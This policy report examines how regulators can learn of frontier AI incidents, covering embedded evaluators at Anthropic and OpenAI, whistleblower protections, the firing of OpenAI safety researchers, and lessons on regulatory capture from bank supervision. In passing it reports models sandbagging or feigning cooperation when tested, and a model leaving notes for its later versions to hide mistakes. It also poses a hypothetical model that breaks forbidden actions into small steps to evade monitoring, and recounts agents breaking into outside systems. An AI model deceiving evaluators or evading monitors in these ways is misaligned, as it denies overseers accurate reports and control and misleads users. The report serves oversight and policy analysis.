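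The known cases are also not a representative sample. Most of the known adverse findings from 2026 involve hacking, but this may only be because hacking is hard to keep secret. An organisation that is broken into may notice and speak out, as Hugging Face did, whereas an internal test that produces a weapon protocol has no outside victim to report it.

A regulator could make a rough estimate of what it is missing by comparing two separate sources, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer reports 20 incidents in a year. The regulator learns of ten from victims and journalists, and five of these are also among the 20. The developer has therefore reported half of the incidents that outsiders found. If it reports the same share of all its incidents, the total is:

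20 × 10 ÷ 5 = 40

The two sources together revealed 25 incidents, so the estimate suggests that another 15 remain hidden. The estimate assumes that the sources are independent, which is unlikely. Large incidents with angry victims tend to reach the regulator through both sources, which makes the overlap too big and the estimate too low. The calculation would be close to meaningless with the handful of cases public in 2026, but a regulator that received hundreds of reports a year could use it to decide which developers to examine more closely.

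### Withheld, late or unnoticed

The Commission can learn about an incident from a newspaper because the developer decided not to disclose it, was slow to report it, or did not know about it.

Proving that a company withheld a finding requires evidence that it knew of the finding and chose not to disclose it when it should have. None of the 2026 cases clearly meets that standard on the public record. Google's comes closest because the company confirmed the incident only after the press had found it. OpenAI also didn't announce the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra before the *Journal* reported them, but it had no clear duty to, and it had stopped the release. The right response to concealment is higher penalties and a better chance of detection.

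Reports are often late because internal procedures are slow. An engineer may need a week to confirm what happened, and lawyers may take another two weeks to decide which authority to tell. Slow procedures could explain OpenAI's delay after it knew about the Medicare portal. Short deadlines help, provided the first report can be incomplete. The EU Code lets a developer record what it doesn't know yet and fill it in later.

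The incidents that developers don't notice may be the most important. OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and at least six weeks to find out about the Medicare portal. Penalties for not reporting can't make a company report an incident it hasn't noticed. They could also discourage it from looking, because under all three sets of rules the reporting period begins when the developer learns of an incident.

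The Code requires developers to look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and by making it easy for users and others to report problems. Most of these sources are outside the company and would have been little help with agents that nobody had noticed leaving a test. The Code's wider monitoring methods would not have helped either, because it defines post-market monitoring as beginning only when a model goes on sale.

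A supervisor could close this gap by requiring developers to keep complete logs of what their agents do outside the company's network, including during tests, and to search those logs within a set time. It should also require three dates in every incident report: when the incident happened, when a person or monitoring system first flagged it, and when someone with the authority to notify the regulator learned of it. With those dates for the Medicare portal, the Australian government could tell whether OpenAI first detected the access in August or had an alert in June that nobody escalated until then.

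## Outside evaluators and employees as a check

A regulator that relies on a developer's own account can't easily tell whether it is complete. The developer may also have missed something, as OpenAI did for at least six weeks after its agents got into the Medicare portal. Outside evaluators and the developer's employees can give the regulator another account.

These sources don't have to be very reliable to change the developer's decision. In the earlier example, a developer facing a possible €600 million fine did better to report a breach once the chance of detection passed 25%. Suppose the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering a hidden breach alone, a 15% chance of hearing about it from an evaluator, and a 10% chance of hearing about it from an employee. If these chances are independent, the breach stays hidden with probability 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90, or 69%. That leaves a 31% chance of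 detection, so the developer does better to report. If the evaluator's contract keeps it from telling anyone, the chance of detection drops to 19%, and the developer does better to stay silent.

### What evaluators can see from inside

Outside evaluators have traditionally received a model shortly before its release, tested it and reported how it behaved. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of hacking, deception, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone for long periods.

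Such tests are becoming less reliable because models can often detect when they are being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that underperform on tests of dangerous abilities or appear more cooperative than they are. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could look harmless in a test and behave differently in use, and argues that evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because evaluation is its business, but O'Brien also recommends standard access for independent evaluators.

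A model can be hard to judge even when it isn't pretending. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test settings.

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and has access to its internal systems and staff. It can compare checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, to look for when a bad behavior appeared and check whether training rewarded it. It can also read alerts from models that only employees use. For example, The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI caught GPT-5.6 Sol leaving instructions for its later versions to hide mistakes from users. This happened during training, so a tester who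 received only the finished model would have been unlikely to find the instructions.

Employees can point an evaluator to problems that no document mentions. For example, an engineer may know that her team stopped running a test because it kept failing.

Outside evaluation can also benefit the developer. Apollo Research argues that an outsider can review confidential training details and publish only the conclusion, which makes the developer's safety claims more credible without revealing its methods. This works only if readers trust the outsider, because they can't check the evidence themselves.

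### Anthropic's arrangement

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

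Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The team works separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

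Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic worries that design details could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. The exclusion of privileged information could be a bigger problem because it may keep METR from reading lawyer-led investigations of serious incidents.

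Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

Other evaluators get fewer rights under Anthropic's three tiers:

- **Limited investigations.** The evaluator studies a narrow question with whatever access Anthropic grants, and needs approval to publish.
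- **Broader access.** The evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions it can publicly challenge.
- **Employee-like access.** The evaluator has similar publication rights and can use internal systems much as an employee would. Only METR has this so far.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is doing a limited investigation of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may give SecureBio more rights afterwards. It makes sense to give a new partner less access until Anthropic knows whether the partner can keep secrets. But for now, the evaluator most likely to understand a bad biology result needs Anthropic's permission to publish it.

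#### How redaction worked in November

On 5 November, METR published two reports on Anthropic under an agreement that predated the embedded team. The reports are the best available evidence of how a right to disclose redactions works in practice.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR told readers this at the top of the report and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

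The conclusions were still uncomfortable for the company. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the main one was that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, while Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

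Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a good reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from a regulator.

### OpenAI's agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to a company statement in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment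 needs.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring system. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.

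Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He seems right, and the work may be very useful, but it isn't much of a check on OpenAI.

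#### Apollo's terms

Apollo will send a team of six for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developer. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, lists four claims for it to assess:

- Training didn't encourage models to subvert the developer's controls.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

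This list is sensible because evidence could disprove any of the claims. Apollo plans to publish two reports covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge those conclusions.

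Stricter terms apply to information from staff. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Apollo also can't talk freely to everyone. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to speak with the assessors, and that if anyone else contacts them, OpenAI must be involved before a substantive conversation. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to more people. The Geek adds that the company can limit access for security or technical reasons, or to protect its intellectual property.

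These terms are still better than those of OpenAI's pilot that summer, because Apollo can at least tell readers when missing evidence weakens a conclusion. In the pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a 61-page report that went to OpenAI, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted.

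### The arrangements compared

Dashes in the table mark missing terms.

| Evaluator and developer | Scope | Duration | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Who approves publication | Authority named to receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents, company practices | Ongoing | METR, from its own funds | Probably METR | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact set categories | None |
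| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Until the review ends | – | Anthropic sets a narrow scope | Anthropic | None |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model tests, simulated attacks, safeguards | – | Anthropic | – | Limited publication rights | None |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about models working against their developer | Four months | – | Apollo, within the four claims | Apollo publishes; OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm some staff information | None |
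| METR at OpenAI | One training run; provisionally, the monitoring system | – | METR, from its own funds | METR, within the chosen run | METR publishes after redaction | None |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests | – | – | – | Transluce publishes after redaction | None |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | – | – | – | Goodfire publishes after redaction | None |

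The last column is the most important for supervision. These arrangements are contracts between private organisations, intended mainly to inform the developer and the public. The EU's Code of Practice gives the AI Office another way to get outside evaluators' findings, since a signatory's model report should include their reports. But that duty arises when a model goes on sale, and it doesn't necessarily give officials the evidence that the developer redacted.

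### One finding under both sets of terms

Suppose a model in training learns to break forbidden actions into small steps so that the monitoring system doesn't detect them. The logs contain traces of this behaviour. An engineer also knows that her manager saw the evidence in March and let training continue, because stopping would have delayed the project by two weeks.

At Anthropic, the engineer could tell the METR team, and METR could look for the traces in the monitoring records. METR could publish that the model had evaded monitoring and that managers had known, because its rights cover incidents and company practices. Anthropic might redact the exact method, since publishing it could help users of other models get around similar monitoring. Readers would learn about the problem and the decision to continue, but would have to trust METR about some of the evidence.

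At OpenAI, this would fall within Apollo's assignment. If the engineer wasn't on the approved list, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing the matter with her, and she might decide not to talk. If she was on the list, Apollo could investigate what she told it. Apollo might confirm from the logs that the model had evaded monitoring, and could then publish that finding even if OpenAI disliked it.

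The manager's decision would be harder to establish, because Apollo would need a document showing it or formal confirmation from OpenAI. Without either, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and that this limited its conclusions. The public would learn that a model had tried to evade monitoring, but not that a manager had known for months.

Under both arrangements, a regulator might learn of the finding only when the public does. METR or Apollo could spend weeks finishing the report and agreeing on redactions while the company kept using the model. The developer would have to report the finding earlier only if the behaviour met the threshold for an incident, and a model escaping monitoring without harming anyone probably wouldn't meet it.

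At OpenAI, outside evaluators would be less likely to find the biology result described earlier in this report, because none of the four assignments is about biological weapons. At Anthropic, METR might come across it while assessing risks more generally.

A notice of redaction is still useful to a regulator because it shows what to ask for. If a report says the developer removed evidence about training speed, the AI Office can name that evidence in a formal request, and the developer can no longer claim there was nothing to find. Giving the regulator the complete report on the day the developer gets it would be simpler. That would protect trade secrets and give officials time to respond before a launch.

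### Disputes about control and independence

#### Who decides what to publish

In the week of the METR announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were worried about losing trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. Another said the underlying difficulty is that the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and important evidence of risk.

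On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms the next day met much of this. METR said in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that its report would openly describe the scope and limitations of its work. Anthropic had already announced its pledge, so letting the talks fail would have been embarrassing. An evaluator without that advantage might have had to accept worse terms.

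#### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic is paying directly for the first phase. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies also announced a joint business group in December 2025. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

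A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accounting is a reasonable precedent. After the Enron scandal, American law barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, because a firm may go easy on a client that also buys its other services.

There is no public evidence that Accenture has softened a finding. But it could lose far more than an evaluation contract by upsetting Anthropic, so a regulator should give its reports less weight than those of an evaluator that sells only evaluations. Anthropic itself says that the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for outside evaluations.

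#### Is METR independent enough?

METR says it takes no money from the large AI companies, though it gets free access to their models. Some critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still doubt its independence because METR and Anthropic have roots in the same AI safety community. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees.

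Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. His argument about social ties has weakened since he made it in September, because METR's November reports disclosed things Anthropic would hardly have chosen to publicise. METR had also criticised Anthropic in May, when it concluded that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Among other things, it criticised a staff survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

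His point about revocation remains strong. METR can work at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners after a bad report. A law could give evaluators similar security by requiring the developer to explain any early termination to the regulator and letting the outgoing evaluator give its own account. Size is also a limit, since six people can follow only part of what a frontier developer does.

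#### Altman's pledge

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and several researchers say OpenAI's agreements fall short of it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow assignments and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None has access to Slack, the messaging service that staff use. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but agrees that the access falls short of the pledge.

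OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for much less than Altman promised.

The critics are right about the pledge, because employees don't usually need permission to speak to most of their colleagues. But Apollo may learn more from the right training data than from thousands of Slack messages, so narrower access can still produce important findings. The next round of agreements will be a better test of whether OpenAI was starting carefully or withdrawing the promise.

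### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, about six weeks before it announced the agreements. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 1 October. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The article adds an allegation that this included sharing confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

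The researchers gave their own accounts a week later. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups, which he understood as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied it. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three sent a joint letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, published on 8 October, saying that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

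They also denied being the source of a press article about security concerns around OpenAI's latest model, as Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and would remain very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. In the full statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also committed to embedding outside assessors. It gave no details of the alleged breach because it generally keeps employment matters private.

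Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company has the right to fire someone who leaks secrets, and it might have legal reasons not to explain the decision. It might also describe an inconvenient conversation as a leak. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR in November, although Korbak called Altman's earlier promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

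Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. An engineer who reads that someone lost his job over contact with METR, but not what he did wrong, cannot tell what is safe to say. OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving staff written rules on what they may share with an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows them. An independent person, such as a retired judge, could review future dismissals of employees who had worked with evaluators and report to the regulator in confidence.

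### Reporting directly to an authority

Employees can also report directly to the government. This is the only route of these in which the developer doesn't choose who receives the information or how they may use it.

#### The European Union

Since late 2025 the AI Office has run a reporting tool for people with a professional connection to an AI model provider. Kinstellar's *New Pressure, New Delays* (2025) explains that these people can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. A first report is often vague, so officials can use follow-up questions to ask for the date of a test, the version of the model and the location of the logs.

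The AI Office promises strict confidentiality. Specific legal protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. Before then, people were protected only if their report also concerned an area that the EU's Whistleblower Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. The directive protects contractors as well as employees. In a dispute, it generally requires the employer to prove that a dismissal was unrelated to the report.

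The directive's main weakness is that it operates through the laws of EU countries, while most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a document, but if she is fired for it, she may have trouble using European law to get her job back.

#### California

SB 53 has protected some of these employees since January 2026. It covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't forbid or punish a report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The protection applies only if the employee reasonably believes that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

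Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform the company's officers and directors every quarter. This would make it harder for an executive who ignored a warning to keep it from the board.

SB 53 may not protect a product manager or an ordinary engineer, even though either could be the one who notices that a test has disappeared. California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report a suspected breach of law, but many adverse findings aren't breaches. SB 53 also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee can safely report to.

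Because of that second gap, SB 53 might not help Korbak if OpenAI fired him for talking to METR. If the company fired him for warning managers about monitoring, as he believes, the law could apply, provided the danger he described was serious enough. A court would need evidence that neither side has published.

#### What a tip can add

An employee can report a finding while there is still time to act on it. If a member of the internal team sent the biology result to the AI Office three weeks before launch, officials could ask the developer that day whether anyone had obtained a usable protocol. They wouldn't have to wait for a filing or an evaluator's report.

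Tips are less useful for routine supervision because they depend on one person noticing a problem and being willing to risk reporting it. That person may have misunderstood a test or may want to hurt a former manager. Officials should treat a tip as a reason to ask for records, not as proof.

The supervisor also needs to question developers in a way that protects its sources. If only three people know about a result, a precise question could reveal who reported it. If an employee reports that her company has narrowed its monitoring filter, the supervisor could ask every frontier developer for all changes to its filters in the past three months. Embedded evaluators should have the same protected route to the supervisor, and their contracts should say they can use it without telling the developer.

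## When the supervisor becomes too deferential

A tip from an employee or an embedded evaluator helps only if the supervisor acts on it. One reason supervisors sometimes don't is regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the interests of the companies it oversees. This can happen to any regulator, but cooperative supervision makes it easier because it relies on close contact, secrecy and discretion.

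Suppose a supervisory team has worked with a developer for two years and trusts its head of testing. She reports a bad result and asks for a week to look into it. The team reasonably agrees, but the week becomes a month. The result is confidential, so no journalist asks why officials are waiting. No rule sets a deadline for them to act, so they haven't broken one. The developer has got the delay it wanted, even though nobody has been dishonest.

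### Jobs, outlook and ability

In material capture, officials go easy on a company because they expect money from it, usually through a future job. In 2014 a former New York Fed examiner who had joined Goldman Sachs obtained confidential supervisory documents from an old colleague still at the Fed. The following year, Goldman paid New York State's financial regulator $50 million over the leak.

Few cases are that blatant, and the evidence on ordinary decisions is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more bank regulators left for industry when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks were hiring regulators more for their expertise than to reward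 leniency.

Cultural capture can happen without any reward to the regulator. Kwak (2013), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators come to share the industry's views because they identify with its people, admire their status and know them socially. David Beim, a finance professor, interviewed New York Fed staff in 2009 about supervision before the financial crisis. One told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

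Officials who lack time or skill can look captured when they aren't. Someone who accepts a weak biology test because she doesn't know a better one needs training or a more experienced colleague, and a ban on industry jobs won't help her. To tell the difference, an agency could show the same evidence to a qualified outsider. If the outsider spots a problem the team missed, the team probably lacks skill, but if the team also saw it and let it go, deference is more likely.

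### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) found that banks that get the most attention from supervisors take less risk, whereas we would expect them to take more if close contact mainly produced deference.

Supervisors spend more time on banks that are already large or risky. Hirtle and colleagues got around this problem by using the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. In 2014 the largest bank holding company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A medium-sized bank can therefore be one of the largest in one district but unremarkable in another. Supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 show that the largest banks in each district got more hours than their size, complexity and condition would predict.

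The researchers then compared these top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. The top-ranked banks had 15–25% lower ratios of non-performing loans (those that borrowers have stopped repaying on time). If 4% of a comparison bank's loans were non-performing, the figure at its more closely supervised counterpart would be 3.0–3.4%. The top-ranked banks also had steadier earnings, and the difference in risk was larger in downturns. They were no less profitable and didn't grow significantly more slowly.

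This is encouraging, but all three economists worked at the New York Fed, which is itself a supervisor. They couldn't rule out other explanations, such as weaker competition in some districts, and the hours don't show what supervisors did with their time. The comparison also left out the largest banks because they had no close match elsewhere. Frontier developers are more like those banks than like a regional lender, since each is large and unusual.

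Similarly, a study cited on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, linked public enforcement actions to later reductions in bank risk.

### When two examiners rate the same bank

Supervisors' attention is less useful if they are lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) measured leniency by comparing the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks. Under a 1994 American law, the two alternate at many state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. They use the same scale, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the bank can't choose whose turn it is.

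Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades in bank ratings and state examiners made 38%. The ratings gap was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. State examiners also gave more upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades.

States with more lenient examiners had higher rates of bank failure, and a wide gap between a bank's state and federal ratings made later distress more likely. This suggests that the tougher ratings were more accurate, though a tougher rating isn't necessarily so. The study covers mostly small banks that were in good condition when the rotation began, so the exact figures may not apply to large companies.

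Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. Local unemployment explained more, because state examiners were more lenient when the local economy was weak. They also had less money and fewer trained staff. Agarwal and colleagues' 2012 draft had named capture by industry as part of the explanation. The two accounts partly overlap, since a bank benefits from leniency even if the examiner only wants to protect local jobs.

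### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to technology companies and had more than $200 billion in assets at its peak. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the bank failed on 10 March 2023. beSpacific quotes an official estimate that the failure cost the deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion.

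Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) supervisors already knew about many of its weaknesses. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings to the bank since 2019, and the 31 still open when it failed included some of its most basic problems. According to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings, SVB had responded to its interest-rate risk by changing the assumptions it used to measure that risk.

On 17 August 2022, supervisors sent SVB's board ratings based partly on work done in 2021, in a letter the Federal Reserve (2023) later released. That month they also told the bank they intended to draw up a confidential enforcement agreement. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* records that officials discussed downgrading SVB's rating for interest-rate risk in January 2023 and had no objections. In February, staff briefed the Federal Reserve's Board on the effects of rising interest rates and specifically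 mentioned SVB. Supervisors were still finalising both the agreement and the downgrade when the bank failed, 205 days after the August letter.

#### Why supervisors didn't act sooner

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the failure. Its *Executive Summary* gives several reasons for the delay. Officials were slow to apply stricter standards as the bank grew and devoted too few resources to it. They also sought consensus and kept gathering evidence while the bank's condition worsened. Policy under earlier leaders had favoured a lighter approach.

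Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to meet a higher burden of proof, although no formal policy required it. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, calls the conclusions about this shift the most interesting and the most nebulous in the review. They are consistent with cultural capture, but also with cautious officials following signals from their bosses. Until the day SVB failed, its chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank. Federal Reserve rules keep such directors out of supervision, and there is no public evidence that he influenced SVB's.

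A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) disputed the diagnosis, arguing that supervisors had been assertive enough but had concentrated on compliance processes while the bank's actual financial risks grew. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) partly supports him. It recommended guidance that would make supervisors look at financial indicators as well as forward-looking risks. SVB's failure gives an AI supervisor another reason to test models itself.

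Barr's team also wrote its review with hindsight and in less than seven weeks. ABA Banking Journal's *Post-mortem reports on bank failures highlight supervisory missteps, call for changes* (2023) points out that the team acknowledged that tougher requirements might not have saved SVB.

Even so, the supervisors had identified serious problems and hadn't made the bank fix them. Disclosure doesn't protect anyone unless somebody acts on it. If a developer had three weeks until launch when it reported the biology result described earlier, a supervisor that took as long as SVB's would still be drafting its response six months after the model's release.

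An AI supervisor should therefore set itself a deadline whenever it records a serious finding. By that date, officials would have to either order a remedy or send someone outside the team a signed explanation of why they hadn't. They could still decide to wait, but at least others in the agency would know they had.

### Why AI supervisors are vulnerable

AP reported in July 2026 that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor AI companies. TNW counted 36 people on the enforcement team, so these may be the same group. If all 38 worked only on five frontier developers, each developer would get fewer than eight, compared with the 15 to 20 people that the Federal Reserve assigned to each of the largest banks. In practice the AI Office has fewer people for frontier developers, because it also oversees smaller companies.

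Low government pay makes the gap hard to close. Thomas's benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay was about $1 million a year, while the maximum on the ordinary American civil-service scale is just under $200,000. An official who could earn five times as much at a developer may worry about her reputation there even if she never receives an offer.

An industry-funded body modelled on FINRA could pay more. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes one to which developers would also lend research and safety staff to help write the audit rules. It accepts that capture is a real concern, but argues that companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying and that a formal body would be easier to watch. But staff on loan would expect to return to their employer, so they shouldn't have the final say on rules their employer finds inconvenient.

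Governments also depend on a few companies for access to models. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute test models by agreement, so a company could respond to a harsh report by withholding early access to its next model. There is no public evidence that either body has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would struggle to notice if it had. The AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand access by law.

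The banking evidence on local unemployment suggests that officials may also go easy on a developer because they want their country or state to do well in AI. AP describes the EU as keen to catch up, so the AI Office might be strict with American companies and more forgiving of a European one.

### Wills's remedies

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills collects measures that regulators in other industries have used against capture. The evidence is better for some than for others, and most cause the supervisor to lose either expertise or trust.

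#### Rotation and distance

Wills would move supervisors to a different company at least every five years. The best evidence for rotation comes from a study of a bank whose loan officers periodically handed their borrowers to a colleague (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010, *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*). When officers expected a handover, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news, presumably because a successor would soon discover anything they had left out.

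Rotation loses knowledge of the company, and that knowledge is the main reason to have a dedicated team. Five years is also a long time in AI. Replacing a third of each team every year would bring in new people to question old decisions while keeping most of the team's experience.

Wills also suggests moving on-site work off-site, so that officials spend less time among the people they supervise. The evidence for this is less favourable. Hirtle and colleagues cite two studies in which banks took more risk and became less profitable after nearby supervisory offices closed. Remote supervision may still suit AI, but it hasn't been shown to correct deference.

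#### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars officials from joining a company they supervised for a set time after they leave office. American law makes senior bank examiners wait one year, and Wills suggests several years. The benefit is uncertain because the studies of patent examiners and bank regulators conflict.

The harm to recruitment is easier to predict. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a three-year ban on joining them after leaving the agency would shut an engineer out of many of the best jobs in her field. The agency could pay her during the ban, but at $200,000 a year that would cost $600,000 for each person who leaves. A paid one-year ban seems a better start, along with a rule that officials stop supervising a company as soon as they discuss a job with it.

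#### Comparison across companies

Examining one issue at several companies makes favouritism easier to see. If one team accepts a testing plan that four other teams would reject, officials can ask why. None of the banking studies above isolates the effect of these examinations. But Agarwal and colleagues could detect lenient examiners only because two groups had rated the same banks, and an AI supervisor could detect leniency in a similar way by comparing developers.

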